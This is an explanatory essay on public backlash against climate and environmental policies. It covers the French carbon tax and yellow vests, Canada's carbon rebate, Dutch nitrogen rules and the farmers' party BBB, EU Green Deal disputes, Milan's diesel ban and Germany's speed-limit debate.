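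Household budget data implied that 70 per cent of households nationwide would gain, but only 14 per cent of respondents thought theirs would. Another 22 per cent expected no change, and 64 per cent expected a loss. The average household stood to gain €24 a year per "consumption unit", which adjusts for household size, but respondents expected to lose €89. Seventeen per cent believed the scheme would reduce pollution and fight climate change, and 19 per cent believed it would benefit the poorest. Ten per cent approved of it and 70 per cent rejected it.

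The researchers then gave randomly chosen respondents information that might change their minds. Telling people that scientists agree on the effectiveness of carbon taxes raised the share who thought the scheme might work by about five percentage points. Telling them that the scheme favoured poorer households had no effect overall, but those with the most mistaken view of their own losses became more likely to think it hurt the poor. In the most direct treatment, the researchers used each respondent's heating, home size and driving to forecast whether a household like theirs would win or lose, and told them the forecast would be right in five cases out of six. The table gives the share in each group who agreed with the forecast afterwards.

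| What they expected before | Agreed when told they would win | Agreed when told they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| To gain | 79% | 82% |
| No effect | 22% | 45% |
| To lose | 12% | 94% |

Only 12 per cent of the people who wrongly expected to lose accepted the correction, compared with 82 per cent of those who wrongly expected to gain, though the second group numbered only a few dozen. Opponents of the tax and supporters of the yellow vests were the least likely to correct their views.

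People's beliefs about the policy had a large influence on their support for it. To measure this, Douenne and Fabre offered variants in which only the poorest 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent received a dividend, and assigned these partly at random. Someone at the 35th percentile of income was equally likely to see the 40 per cent variant, which would pay them, or the 30 per cent variant, which would not. From such comparisons, they estimate that being convinced of a financial gain raises the chance of accepting the policy by about 50 percentage points, and being convinced that it cuts emissions raises it by about 40. In the working paper, they calculate that approval could reach 90 per cent if every mistaken belief disappeared. That figure is extrapolated from the minority whose beliefs changed, and nobody has found a way to change the beliefs of the rest. When the dividend was limited to the poorest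 20 per cent, 43 per cent of those who would receive it accepted the policy or were undecided, compared with 36 per cent of the others.

Timing and wording also affected the answers. A survey by the French environment agency in July 2018 had found 48 per cent in favour of raising the carbon tax, and support later returned to about half. When a question in Douenne and Fabre's own survey left out the effect on prices, 37 per cent approved of a rise with the revenue returned to everyone. The figure of 10 per cent therefore reflects how people responded to a detailed list of costs during a revolt.

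### Which climate policies the same people supported

The respondents who turned down the dividend were worried about climate change and favoured strong measures against it. Seventy-two per cent supported stricter insulation standards for new buildings, while stricter pollution standards for new vehicles and a tax on aviation fuel each had 70 per cent support. Forty-four per cent supported banning polluting vehicles from city centres. Other charges had little support, with 17 per cent for a tax on red meat and 14 per cent for urban tolls. Respondents were most likely to say they would accept a carbon tax if the revenue went to investment in the energy transition, and least likely if it went to equal payments to everyone. Sixty-one per cent said they would accept one if the revenue funded a lower rate of VAT, and 55 per cent if it funded payments to people who cannot avoid using fuel.

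Support for the standards would probably have been somewhat lower if the survey had listed a price for each measure, as it did for the dividend scheme. Stricter rules for cars and buildings raise prices too, and Douenne and Fabre cite American estimates that fuel-economy standards cost three to six times as much as a petrol tax for the same cut in emissions. Still, most people accepted a tax on flying, so they can't have objected to taxes as such. The French Council of Economic Analysis' *The French and Climate Policies* reports a June 2021 survey that again found wide support for public investment and subsidised compulsory renovation.

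The French revolt was thus mainly against the tax, and the climate goal had a good deal of support. Reungoat and her colleagues found that 88 per cent of yellow vests in the southern region of Occitanie accepted that climate change is real, about the same as other residents. But in Douenne and Fabre's national data, members of the movement were about 21 points less likely than its opponents to attribute climate change to human activity, after controlling for age, education and politics. Some members evidently doubted the goal, but their doubts do not explain why 70 per cent of the country rejected the scheme.

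The problem respondents named most often was that the scheme would penalise rural households, followed by the suspicion that it was a pretext for raising taxes. Of those who drove to work, 58 per cent said they could not switch to public transport, walking or cycling. An equal dividend does little to compensate such people if they drive a lot. Douenne calculated that, even if the revenue from the 2016–2018 tax increases had been shared equally, a quarter of the poorest tenth of households would have lost more than €32 a year per consumption unit. The median loss in the richest tenth would have been smaller. Governments find it hard to identify the households that lose most, because the losses depend on where people live, how they heat their homes and much else that official data do not capture.

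### Canada pays the money back

The dividend in the French survey was hypothetical and would have come from a government that many respondents did not trust, whereas Canada paid households a real one. From 2019 the federal government imposed a charge on fuels in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own. These were at first Ontario, Manitoba, Saskatchewan and New Brunswick, and Alberta was added in 2020. The charge began at C$20 a tonne and had reached C$80 by 2024. About 90% of the money went back to households, in equal amounts for families of the same size in the same province. A family of four in Ontario received C$307 in the first year and C$1,120 a year by 2024. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that most households got back more than the charge cost them directly. The same office's estimates were less favourable when they also counted effects on wages and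 investment income, and opponents of the charge quoted those.

Researchers had long found that people in surveys and focus groups prefer a carbon tax with refunds to one without. The newsletter Volts points out that such taxes have done less well in real votes, citing a 2016 referendum in Washington State in which voters heavily rejected a tax that would have returned its revenue. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) therefore studied Canada and Switzerland, where households were already receiving refunds. They surveyed a panel of Canadians several times before and after the carbon charge took effect, and a large sample of Swiss residents.

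Many recipients did not know about the money. Erick Lachapelle, one of the researchers, explains in the interview *General public misunderstands carbon-tax rebates in Canada* (2022) that the rebate came through the federal income tax, where it is easy to miss. Others knew of it but underestimated the amount. When the researchers told some respondents what their own household received, support rose modestly in Switzerland. In Canada it did not rise and may have fallen, especially among Conservative voters. People's views of the rebates were tied more closely to their party than to an informed estimate of what they gained or lost. *Limited evidence that carbon tax rebates have increased public support for carbon* (2022), a shorter briefing from the same team, advises governments not to assume that rebates will win voters over where parties and interest groups are fighting about climate policy.

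The early rebates were arguably small and badly presented. Smart Prosperity Institute (2022) reports that Lachapelle suggested posting cheques to make them more visible. The government tried to improve matters by switching to quarterly payments in 2022 and renaming them the Canada Carbon Rebate in 2024, so that people would know what they were for. By then inflation had made the cost of living a leading political issue, and the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, was campaigning across the country to "axe the tax". In October 2023 the Liberal government exempted home heating oil for three years, a concession that mostly helped the Atlantic provinces and gave people elsewhere a reason to call the charge unfair.

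Mark Carney promised to scrap the consumer charge while running to lead the Liberal Party, which had introduced the charge and won two elections with it. He became prime minister in March 2025 and set the charge to zero from 1 April, before the Conservatives could remove it. Households received a last rebate in April, and the Liberals won the election a few days later. Carney kept the separate carbon price on large industrial emitters, which voters do not see on their receipts.

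### Misperception, distrust and party conflict

Misperception is the explanation with the best causal evidence, since Douenne and Fabre showed that people who come to expect a gain are much more willing to accept the tax. But it explains less of the revolt than this evidence suggests, because the evidence concerns a dividend that France never paid. The tax that people rebelled against had no dividend and did burden the poor more heavily. Opposition also partly caused the mistaken beliefs about the survey's scheme, as the people most hostile to the tax had the most mistaken beliefs and were the quickest to dismiss good news.

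The reason they dismissed the forecast is less certain. In the 2020 working paper, Douenne and Fabre stressed motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept information that suits what one already wants to believe. They noted that the gap between supporters and opponents in accepting the forecast widened with education, as one would expect if educated people are better at finding reasons to ignore unwelcome facts. In the published article, *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), they more cautiously described the pattern as "consistent with distrust, uncertainty, or motivated reasoning". Distrust is a sensible response for someone who has watched fuel taxes rise for four years and now hears that the next rise will make them richer. The forecast also allowed for error in one case out of six, and a person with an old boiler and a long commute might reasonably expect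 to be that case.

*Analysis of the determinants of support and participation in carbon tax riots*, which uses a survey of more than 1,000 people in French cities, found that those satisfied with public services had less sympathy for the yellow vests. People who see what their taxes pay for may be more willing to believe that a new tax has a purpose, but contented people may also be less drawn to protest.

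Party conflict explains much more of the backlash in Canada than in France. Douenne and Fabre found no sign that French people took their views on climate change from party cues. Respondents' attitude to the yellow vests predicted how badly they misjudged the dividend, but whether they were on the left or right did not. In Canada the two main parties took opposite positions on the charge from the start, and voters interpreted the rebate along party lines. Jasmin Logg-Scarvell, in a 2025 article for the Carnegie Endowment that the BACKLASH project summarises, also treats disputes among elites as central to the conflicts over carbon pricing in Canada and Australia.

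A rebate can therefore correct an unfair burden without correcting people's beliefs about it. Part of the problem is that drivers pay the charge every time they fill up, while the rebate arrives separately and the climate benefit is decades away, as the 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing* describes. Neither country tried paying households a visible dividend for a year or two before raising the price of fuel. That would let people experience the payments before political parties shaped their opinions of them, but it would also have a large upfront cost for the government. France instead looked for a fairer set of measures, and Macron asked a climate convention of 150 randomly selected citizens to propose them.

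## Dutch nitrogen rules and the farmers' party

France and Canada could drop their fuel charges because no law obliged them to cut emissions in that way. The Dutch government has had less freedom over nitrogen pollution. European law requires it to protect certain heaths, dunes and bogs, and since 2019 judges have refused to let it approve farms, roads and houses on the promise that pollution will fall later. The government's plans to cut emissions set off years of protest by farmers, and in March 2023 a farmers' party came first in the provincial elections. The party lost most of its voters within months, though it later spent time in government. In November 2026 another cabinet sent parliament a bill for large cuts.

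### A permit scheme that relied on future cuts

Nitrogen reaches nature reserves through the air, as ammonia from manure and as nitrogen oxides from engines and factories. It fertilises naturally poor soils, so grasses crowd out heather and peat moss. Each habitat has a critical deposition value, the level of nitrogen above which nature is at risk of damage (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar*, government announcement, 2026). Many Dutch reserves lie among livestock farms and receive far more nitrogen than their critical values.

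The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 allows authorities to approve a project only if they are certain that it will not harm a protected site. On a strict reading, this leaves little room for new sources of nitrogen near a reserve that already receives too much. In July 2015 the Dutch government introduced the Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS) to make room for them. Officials forecast how far nitrogen deposition would fall as barns became cleaner and other measures took effect, and they let new projects use part of that reduction before it happened. Projects that added only a little nitrogen needed no permit, and their owners only had to notify the authorities.

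A hypothetical example shows the scheme's weakness. Suppose a bog can tolerate 7 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year but receives 25 kg. Officials expect cleaner barns to remove 3 kg, and they make half of that reduction available for new permits.

25 − 3 + 1.5 = 23.5 kg if the barns perform as expected

25 − 1 + 1.5 = 25.5 kg if they remove only 1 kg

In the second case the bog ends up worse off than before, and the new farms are already in business.

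Two nature groups, Mobilisation for the Environment and Behoud de Peel, challenged six livestock permits, according to a letter from the agriculture ministry to parliament (Ministerie van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit, *Voortgang Natura 2000*, 2019). The farms were in the province of Noord-Brabant, and their nitrogen reached places including two nearby peat reserves (Raad van State, *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2*, 2019). The Raad van State, or Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, first put questions to the EU's Court of Justice. That court answered in November 2018 that authorities may count a measure's benefit only if it is certain when they approve the project. On 29 May 2019 the Council of State held that the Dutch scheme breached the directive, according to a commentary by the law firm Stibbe (*The impact of the Division’s PAN decision*).

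### From stalled permits to tractors

The ruling immediately and severely affected individual businesses and plans for flood protection, roads, housing and climate policy, as the Ministerie van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit told parliament two weeks later. Builders waited for permits that provinces could no longer issue. Farmers who had expanded after a simple notification, as the rules then allowed, learned that they needed a permit after all.

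On 1 October 2019 thousands of farmers drove tractors to The Hague and blocked motorways on the way. *Place-based resentment and party support in multiparty systems* (Huijsmans and van der Brug, 2025) traces the protests to the government's announcement of measures to restructure farming, the largest source of nitrogen emissions. Late in 2019 Caroline van der Plas, an agricultural journalist, co-founded the BoerBurgerBeweging (BBB), or Farmer-Citizen Movement. It won one seat in the 2021 national election.

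A law passed that year required half of all nitrogen-sensitive protected land to be below its critical value by 2030, and 74 per cent by 2035. In December 2021 the parties forming a new coalition under Mark Rutte agreed to bring the 74 per cent target forward to 2030, which meant roughly halving emissions by then. They set aside about €24 billion for the countryside. In June 2022 the nitrogen minister, Christianne van der Wal, published a map of the reductions each area would need, from 12 per cent up to 95 per cent close to some reserves.

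The map met Patashnik's conditions for counter-mobilization almost exactly. Dairy farmers could find their farms on it and see the percentage, but not what would happen to their businesses. Farmers already had unions, cooperatives and, since 2019, protest groups with experience of blocking roads. That summer they blockaded supermarket distribution centres, and some went to the minister's home. Nine months later they could take the issue to the polls, in elections for the provincial assemblies that would have to carry out the reductions and would also elect the Senate.

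The BBB won 19.2 per cent of the vote in March 2023, according to I&O Research's *Politieke peiling Tweede Kamer* (2023). Huijsmans and van der Brug report that it came first in all twelve provinces. Euronews' *Dutch farmers protest party in shock victory in provincial elections* (2023) describes the result as a rebuke to Rutte's coalition.

### Who voted for a farmers' party

Farmers supported the party heavily. In Nieuwe Oogst's *Verkiezingen 2023* (2023), a farming newspaper's survey a month before the election, 72.8 per cent of some 1,900 self-selected respondents intended to vote for it. But there are too few farmers to explain the result. Turnout was near 58 per cent of about 13.3 million eligible voters, so the BBB's share comes to nearly 1.5 million votes. Even if four people on each of the country's roughly 50,000 farms had voted for the party, they would have supplied only about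 one in seven of its votes.

Most voters did not rank nitrogen high either. When Ipsos (2023) asked which themes were guiding people's choice of party, 13 per cent named nitrogen, 36 per cent the cost of living and 38 per cent health care. For *Zetelpeilingen Provinciale Statenverkiezingen ‘23*, Kanne, van der Schelde and Haagsma (2023) polled 8,196 people in the second week before the vote and asked a looser question, which subjects played an important part. Nitrogen was chosen by 34 per cent of all voters and 61 per cent of BBB voters.

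In the same poll, the party had the support of 26 per cent of voters in the most rural municipalities and 5 per cent in the most urban ones. It had 22 per cent among people with little formal education and 7 per cent among the highly educated. It had attracted about a fifth of the people who had voted for the Christian Democrats, the traditional party of the countryside, in 2021, about a fifth of those who had voted for the radical-right PVV, and 17 per cent of former Socialist Party voters. Kanne and his colleagues conclude from voters' explanations that the BBB did well mainly because people had lost faith in established politics and wanted to vote against it, although they also sided with the farmers.

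An academic survey of more than 2,800 people just after the election supports much of this. In *Burgers en boeren in beweging*, Vollaard, Binnema and colleagues (2023) found that the BBB drew more previous non-voters than other parties did, and that turnout rose mainly in the less urban east. Voters dissatisfied with the national cabinet punished the coalition parties, while most did not know which parties governed their own province. Voters also tended to choose parties close to their own position on farming and nature, even after accounting for how far left or right they stood.

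Huijsmans and van der Brug tested whether resentment on behalf of one's region predicts party support beyond what general distrust explains. They used national election surveys from 2017, 2021 and 2023. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that politicians in The Hague do not care about their region, and from 0 to 10 how likely they were ever to vote for each party. In 2023, each step up the resentment scale was associated with a rating 0.40 points higher for the BBB. The difference fell to 0.18 after the researchers controlled for distrust of parliament, populism, views on immigration and several other attitudes. At that rate, someone who strongly agreed with the statement would rate the party about 0.7 points higher than an otherwise similar person who strongly disagreed.

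That is a modest effect, but the link between regional resentment and support for radical-right parties disappeared once the researchers made the same adjustments. Resentment rose between 2017 and 2023 almost everywhere outside the large western cities, though the gap between the west and the rest of the country had not yet widened significantly in 2021. The surveys can't show whether resentment led people to the BBB or the BBB led people to see their troubles as a regional grievance, and they measure only the political side of resentment, using a single statement. Still, the party's broad support makes more sense if people saw nitrogen policy as one more decision by a distant government. A nurse in a Drenthe village could see the map that way even with nothing to lose from it.

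### Delay and ambition

The BBB's supporters usually blamed the targets for being too ambitious, while nature groups blamed governments for putting off action for years. The order of events partly supports the nature groups' view. Farmers first drove their tractors to The Hague two years before the coalition adopted the goal of halving emissions by 2030. The 2015 scheme, which had let farms expand while the problem remained, had already collapsed.

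Delay also made the later cuts steeper. If the government had started in 2015, it would have had to cut emissions by an average of 3.3 per cent of the starting level each year to halve them by 2030. Starting in 2022 with the same deadline, it had to cut 6.25 per cent a year. Faster cuts leave farmers less time to pay off a barn or wait until retirement to close the business.

The government had a last warning before the Dutch ruling ended the scheme. The Ministerie van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit wrote to parliament about the EU court's judgment in November 2018, six months before that ruling. Chris Backes, a professor of environmental law at Utrecht, later told parliament that some public bodies had started work on new legal and factual grounds for their decisions straight after the EU judgment. The municipality of Veldhoven did so for a road project. Six months would have been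 enough time to prepare builders and farmers for the loss of the scheme, though not to clean the air over the bogs.

Delay also harmed trust. The farmers who had notified the authorities and expanded had followed the government's instructions, and the ruling left them exposed to enforcement. One of them went to court to make the State legalise his farm. Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Gerechtshof ‘s-Hertogenbosch over PAS-melders* reports that an appeal court refused in February 2026 because a civil judge may not order the State to change its laws or policy. The court left open a claim for damages. This experience gave farmers good reason to doubt that the next official promise would last.

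But cuts this large would have caused conflict on any timetable. A 95 per cent reduction near a reserve would end most ordinary livestock farming there, whether it took eight years or fifteen. Farmers near the reserves fought the policy because the cuts were so large, though delay was much of the reason they had so little time and so little confidence in the government. It is harder to say how the other 1.3 million or so BBB voters would have reacted to an earlier, slower programme, since many of them were voting against the cabinet in general.

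### The party in government

The BBB lost support sooner than its victory had suggested. I&O Research still had it at 17.5 per cent in June 2023. In July the Rutte government collapsed over migration. Many voters then considered migration the country's most important problem, according to *Van Onderstroom naar Doorbraak* (2024), NKO's analysis of the next national election. In that election, in November 2023, the BBB won seven of the 150 seats in the lower house, and the PVV came first. Most of the BBB's decline came before it held national office, so its record in office can't explain it. Once attention moved to migration, protest voters had other parties to choose from.

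Despite holding few seats, the BBB entered a coalition with the PVV and two other parties in July 2024 and took charge of the agriculture ministry. The new government scrapped the €24 billion fund and abandoned the earlier deadline. The previous government's voluntary farm buyout schemes continued.

The courts then made the problem harder. In December 2024 the Council of State ruled that unused room in an old permit could no longer cover new emissions without a new permit. In January 2025 a court in The Hague ruled for Greenpeace and ordered the State to meet the existing legal target for 2030 or pay a €10 million penalty. The State appealed. That government fell in June 2025, again over migration, and the BBB kept only four seats in the election that October.

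Rob Jetten of the liberal party D66 then formed a minority coalition with the Christian Democrats and the conservative-liberal VVD, according to Večernji list's *Najmlađi premijer u povijesti Nizozemske*. In June 2026 his cabinet agreed on a €20 billion nitrogen package, which *Dutch cabinet agrees plan to slash nitrogen pollution levels* (Pascoe, 2026) describes as a first major test of the cabinet's promise to end the gridlock. The plan includes zones one kilometre wide around 15 major reserves and 500 metres wide around 85 others (Cakirtekin, 2026, *Dutch Cabinet approves plan to reduce nitrogen emissions*).

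The bill that followed on 3 November changes the law's targets from how much nitrogen lands on protected nature to how much each sector emits. The government argues that farmers and firms have more control over emissions. The percentages come from *Nitrogen law falls short for farmers but may help housebuilding* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

| Plan | Aim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Law of 2021 | 50% of nitrogen-sensitive protected land below its critical value | 2030 |
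| Law of 2021 | 74% of that land | 2035 |
| Rutte's coalition, December 2021 | 74% of that land, with emissions roughly halved | 2030 |
| Bill of November 2026 | Farm emissions 42–46% below 2019; industry and transport 50% below | 2035 |

The new plan's cut for farmers is slightly smaller than the Rutte plan's and is due five years later. The new plan is also more definite about what happens if nobody acts. Provinces have until September 2028 to propose their own measures for the zones. Otherwise, national rules will apply, including a limit of 1.5 livestock units per hectare across an area. Rijksoverheid puts the support for farmers in the zones at more than €9 billion. The government will first measure progress in early 2028 and promises to intervene if emissions are not on course.

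Greenpeace supported the zones but complained that the June package abolished the legal targets and gave the State five more years to comply with the court ruling Greenpeace had won, as Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Reactie Greenpeace op de stikstofpakket van het kabinet* reports. The State's appeal was still pending when the bill appeared, and Greenpeace did not expect the plans to strengthen it, according to Nieuwe Oogst's *‘Stikstofaanpak maakt hoger beroep tegen Greenpeace niet sterker’* (2026).

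### What the legal duty did

Dutch voters could elect a new government, which could change the national targets or cut the funding. But it could not repeal the Habitats Directive without the agreement of other EU countries and the European Parliament. Because the directive still applied, cancelling the Rutte plan did not restore the situation before 2019. The reserves were still overloaded with nitrogen, permits were still hard to obtain, and nature groups could return to court.

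The duty also meant that inaction affected people outside farming. Repealing a fuel tax costs drivers nothing, but failing to cut nitrogen holds up housing and roads, which gives builders a reason to want farm emissions reduced. NL Times' *Dutch farmers denounce sweeping nitrogen emissions cuts* (2026) reports that business groups joined environmental organisations in welcoming the June package, while farmers' groups called it devastating. In parliament, right-wing opposition parties pressed for a softer version. The agriculture minister, Jaimi van Essen, replied that weakening parts of the package would risk a return to "standstill", according to Gore-Langton's *Cabinet stands firm on nitrogen plans after heated debate* (2026). NL Times' *Gov't "apprehensive" to weaken nitrogen plan after heated debate; PRO provides majority* (2026) reports that the left-wing party PRO offered the minority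 cabinet the votes it needed, on condition that it did not weaken the plan. The offer gave the cabinet a reason to hold firm beyond those the courts had given it.

Judges could block permits and set deadlines, but they could not decide which farms should shrink or who should pay them. They also sometimes held back a government that did act. Noord-Brabant had made its own ammonia rules for livestock farms, and in October 2026, seven years after the Council of State's ruling, a judge praised the province for taking responsibility while national measures were lacking. Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Rechter* (2026) reports that the same judge barred the province from enforcing the rules until after 1 February 2027, because farmers still knew too little about national support and the planned zones.

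A legal duty of this kind protects a goal from the next election, but it doesn't make the policy more acceptable to the people it burdens. It also lets politicians present a cut as something that judges or Brussels demand, which is a poor answer to people who already think that The Hague ignores them. Governments could still choose the pace, the compensation and how to divide the burden, but they had postponed those choices until there was little time left to bargain. The cabinet plans to decide in January 2027 which reserves will have zones around them. The next provincial elections are due that March, so farmers will again vote within a few months of seeing a map.

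## The European reaction against climate and nature rules, 2023 to 2024

The Dutch nitrogen cuts rest on a European directive from 1992. By 2023 the European Union was adding to such rules under the European Green Deal, a programme launched in 2019 to make the EU climate-neutral by 2050 and reverse the decline of its wildlife. Over the next year farmers drove tractors into Brussels and other capitals, and the EU and its member states weakened or withdrew several measures. In June 2024 the Greens lost a quarter of their seats in the European Parliament. Opinion surveys show that European voters turned against environmental policy much less than many commentators concluded.

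### Four disputed measures

Of the laws that survived, the Nature Restoration Law came closest to defeat. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in 2022 that member states start restoring at least 20 per cent of the EU's land and sea by 2030. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament, campaigned against the law, but its motion to reject it failed in July 2023 by 324 votes to 312. The Parliament softened the rules for farmland and approved the final text in February 2024 by 329 votes to 275.

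The law then needed backing from governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, and Hungary withdrew its support in March. On 17 June Austria's environment minister, Leonore Gewessler of the Greens, voted for the law against her chancellor's wishes, bringing the share in favour to 66.07 per cent. Austria has about 2 per cent of the EU's population, so the law would have failed without her vote. Governments had until 1 September 2026 to submit draft restoration plans. The law will have little effect on landowners until those plans name places and measures, so the local conflicts may still come.

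The Commission proposed a regulation to halve the use and risk of chemical pesticides by 2030. The Parliament rejected it in November 2023 by 299 votes to 207, with 121 abstentions. In February 2024, as farmers protested across Europe, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. A weaker directive from 2009 still applies.

Farmers also won changes to the conditions on their subsidies. To receive full payments, most arable farmers had to leave 4 per cent of their land fallow or otherwise unproductive, as a refuge for insects and birds. The Commission proposed ending this condition in March 2024, and the change became law within about two months. The new law also exempted farms of up to ten hectares from checks and penalties. Farmers kept their subsidies, and no organised group lost income when the condition ended.

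The farmers were protesting about more than environmental rules. Jones and Youngs (2025), in *Confronting Backlash Against Europe's Green Transition*, also list cheap imports, rising costs, falling food prices and resentment of closed decision-making in Brussels. They say the farmers succeeded partly because they presented their troubles as an immediate crisis, and partly because farmers and large agricultural businesses have a privileged position in EU policymaking. Relaxing the fallow rule did not address import prices, but the EU could do it quickly.

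In early 2023 newspapers published a draft of Germany's heating law that would have required every new heating system to run on at least 65 per cent renewable energy from January 2024. For many houses that meant a heat pump, which costs much more to install than a gas boiler, and the government had not yet decided how much of the difference it would pay. Jones and Youngs describe thousands of people marching against what they called the Green Party's "heating ideology". The liberal Free Democrats, who governed with the Greens, also attacked the bill.

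The version that parliament passed in September 2023 applied at first only to new buildings on new estates. Owners of existing homes could wait until their town had a heating plan, and could claim subsidies of up to 70 per cent. The coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats that took office in 2025 had nevertheless promised to abolish the law, and in February 2026 it agreed to drop the law's main requirement, the 65 per cent rule.

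| Measure | Original demand | Result by mid-2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature Restoration Law | Restoration under way on 20% of land and sea by 2030 | Passed, with softer rules for farmland | In force; draft national plans due in September |
| Pesticide regulation | Use and risk halved by 2030 | Withdrawn | Directive of 2009 still applies |
| Subsidy conditions | 4% of arable land left unproductive | Condition abolished | Farmers may set land aside voluntarily for extra pay |
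| German heating law | 65% renewable energy in every new system from 2024 | Passed, with delays and subsidies | Government has agreed to drop the 65% rule |

### What Milan's diesel ban did to votes

None of these disputes can show whether a green rule changes how people vote, because too much else was happening at the time. A traffic ban in Milan provides better evidence. In July 2018 the city's centre-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced a weekday ban on the most polluting cars in "Area B", where 97 per cent of residents live. The Lega, a right-wing populist party, led the opposition and called the ban an attack on poorer residents.

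*The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) used the arbitrary line that Milan's ban drew between similar cars. The EU sorts cars into emission classes, with higher numbers for newer and cleaner models. Milan banned Euro 4 diesel cars but allowed Euro 4 petrol cars and both diesel and petrol Euro 5 cars. In January 2021 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,073 Milanese car owners for the study. When the mayor announced the ban, 293 of them owned a Euro 4 diesel and 412 owned one of these three permitted types.

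The Lega's national vote roughly doubled between the Italian election of 2018 and the European election of May 2019, so comparing banned drivers' votes before and after the announcement would prove little. Diesel drivers might also vote differently from petrol drivers, and owners of older cars from owners of newer ones. The researchers removed both differences with a method called difference-in-differences. Some invented figures for the Lega's share of the vote show how it works.

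| | Diesel | Petrol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 4 | 37% (banned) | 22% | 15 points |
| Euro 5 | 26% | 24% | 2 points |

Diesel and petrol drivers differ by 2 points in the Euro 5 row, where neither group faces a ban. Subtracting that from the 15-point gap in the Euro 4 row leaves 13 points as the effect of the ban. This assumes that the gap would have been the same in both classes without the ban.

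After controlling for age, sex, education and income, the article's average estimate of the effect was 13.5 percentage points, in a sample where 24.4 per cent voted for the Lega. Two checks support a causal reading. Before the announcement, owners of Euro 4 diesels had not been moving towards the Lega any faster than other owners. There was also no effect when the researchers treated Euro 5 diesels as if they had been banned and compared their owners with those of newer cars. Colantone and colleagues later published a correction after finding a mistake in their computer code, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

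The drivers had a clear reason to be angry, because their median reported loss was €3,750, about 17 per cent of a typical resident's gross annual income. They rejected the measure that charged them, but they still shared its goal and did not become hostile to environmental policy. They were as likely as other drivers to support climate neutrality by 2050, and somewhat more likely to express interest in paying for a tree or donating to a local anti-smog group. They were also 36 points more likely to say that governments and big firms, more than citizens, were responsible for protecting the environment.

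The ban strengthened the Lega among these drivers without measurably reducing their support for the mayor's Democratic Party. Only 3 per cent of the people who switched to the Lega between the two elections had voted Democratic, and about half had voted for small parties. The Democratic Party may even have gained among residents whose cars the ban did not affect, but the study was not designed to measure this.

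From April 2019, residents could apply to the city for help with buying a cleaner vehicle or a public transport pass. Drivers of banned cars who received this help were no more likely to switch to the Lega than drivers whose cars were still allowed. This is encouraging but far from proof that compensation works. Recipients had to apply, and applicants may already have trusted the city council more. The first round was open only to people on low incomes and began a month before the election. Some people counted as compensated in the study may have received nothing until 2020, when the city dropped the income limit, so they could at most have been hoping for a payment when they voted.

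It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. The ban on Euro 4 diesels took effect in October 2019, four months after the vote, so the drivers were reacting to a loss they expected. TUM's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) reports research from Munich and Vienna in which many people soon stopped resisting restrictions such as smoking bans and speed limits once these came into force. Milan held no other election between the announcement and the survey that could have shown whether the drivers calmed down. Drivers may also find it harder to get used to a bill for thousands of euros than to a smoking ban.

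### Losing money and losing standing

The Milan result fits a wider pattern. In *Green backlash and right-wing populism*, a 2025 working paper published in a journal later that year, Bosetti, Colantone and colleagues reviewed research on the political consequences of climate policy. They conclude that there is a backlash among citizens harmed by climate policies, that right-wing populist parties gain most from it, and that these parties' success in turn weakens climate policy. The review is narrative, so it interprets the studies without pooling their numbers into one estimate. It focuses on people who lose from climate policy and provides much less evidence about the far larger number who lose little or nothing.

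Policies can also impose losses that are not financial. Political Science Now's *When the Green Transition Climate Policy Fuels Backlash* summarises a German study by Heddesheimer, Hilbig and Voeten of workers in carbon-intensive industries. These workers moved towards far-right parties before their jobs disappeared, when they sensed that society regarded their industries as obsolete or undesirable. Their grievance resembles the loss of status in Patashnik's theory of backlash, and money for a new car would not address it. This suggests that if the compensation in Milan worked, it may have done so because the grievance there was mostly about money.

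### Germany's missing speed limit

A speed limit on German motorways would add a few minutes to drivers' journeys and cost them hardly any money, yet governments have failed to introduce one for half a century. According to DW's *Germany's Autobahn*, only 30 per cent of the network has limits, and elsewhere the government recommends a top speed of 130 km/h. A general limit once lasted a few months, amid outrage and protests from ADAC, the country's main motoring club. More than half of Germans now support a limit, including ADAC members.

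Politicians have not followed them. The upper house of parliament voted down a 130 km/h speed limit in February 2020, when carmakers also opposed it (Fortune, 2020). The Free Democrats kept a limit out of their 2021 coalition agreement with the Social Democrats and Greens. The Christian Social Union, the conservative party that governs Bavaria, started a petition against a limit.

*Roadblocks of polarization* (Grünwald and Patterson, 2025), as summarized by Climate Matters, found that suspicion of the proponents' motives greatly strengthened the opposition. Evidence about emissions or journey times cannot easily answer the charge that supporters will use any crisis to promote a speed limit, because each new reason looks like another pretext.

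Politicians and the established media appealed to freedom more than citizens did, so parties probably did much to turn a minor traffic rule into a question of principle. They could not have invented all of the opposition, since many Germans do object to a speed limit. But the parties kept the limit from becoming law even though there was no public revolt, or even a majority against it. If the research from Munich and Vienna is right that resistance fades after a rule takes effect, blocking the limit also prevented people from getting used to it.

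### Did European opinion turn?

The European election of June 2024 offers some evidence of a voter backlash. The Greens fell from 71 seats to 53, while parties more sceptical of climate policy gained. In Germany, where the Greens were in government and had championed the heating law, their share of the vote fell from 20.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.9 per cent. Results varied by country, however, and in Denmark the Socialist People's Party, which sits with the Greens in the European Parliament, came first.

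Surveys also show some decline in public concern about climate change and support for climate policy. In the EU's Eurobarometer polls, the share of people who called climate change a serious problem was 93 per cent in both 2021 and 2023, then fell to 85 per cent in early 2025. Support for making the EU climate-neutral by 2050 fell from 88 per cent in 2023 to 81 per cent in early 2025. These declines fit poorly with Jones and Youngs's view that public support for more ambitious climate policy has, if anything, grown. But the majorities remain large, which fits even less with a mass conversion to climate scepticism.

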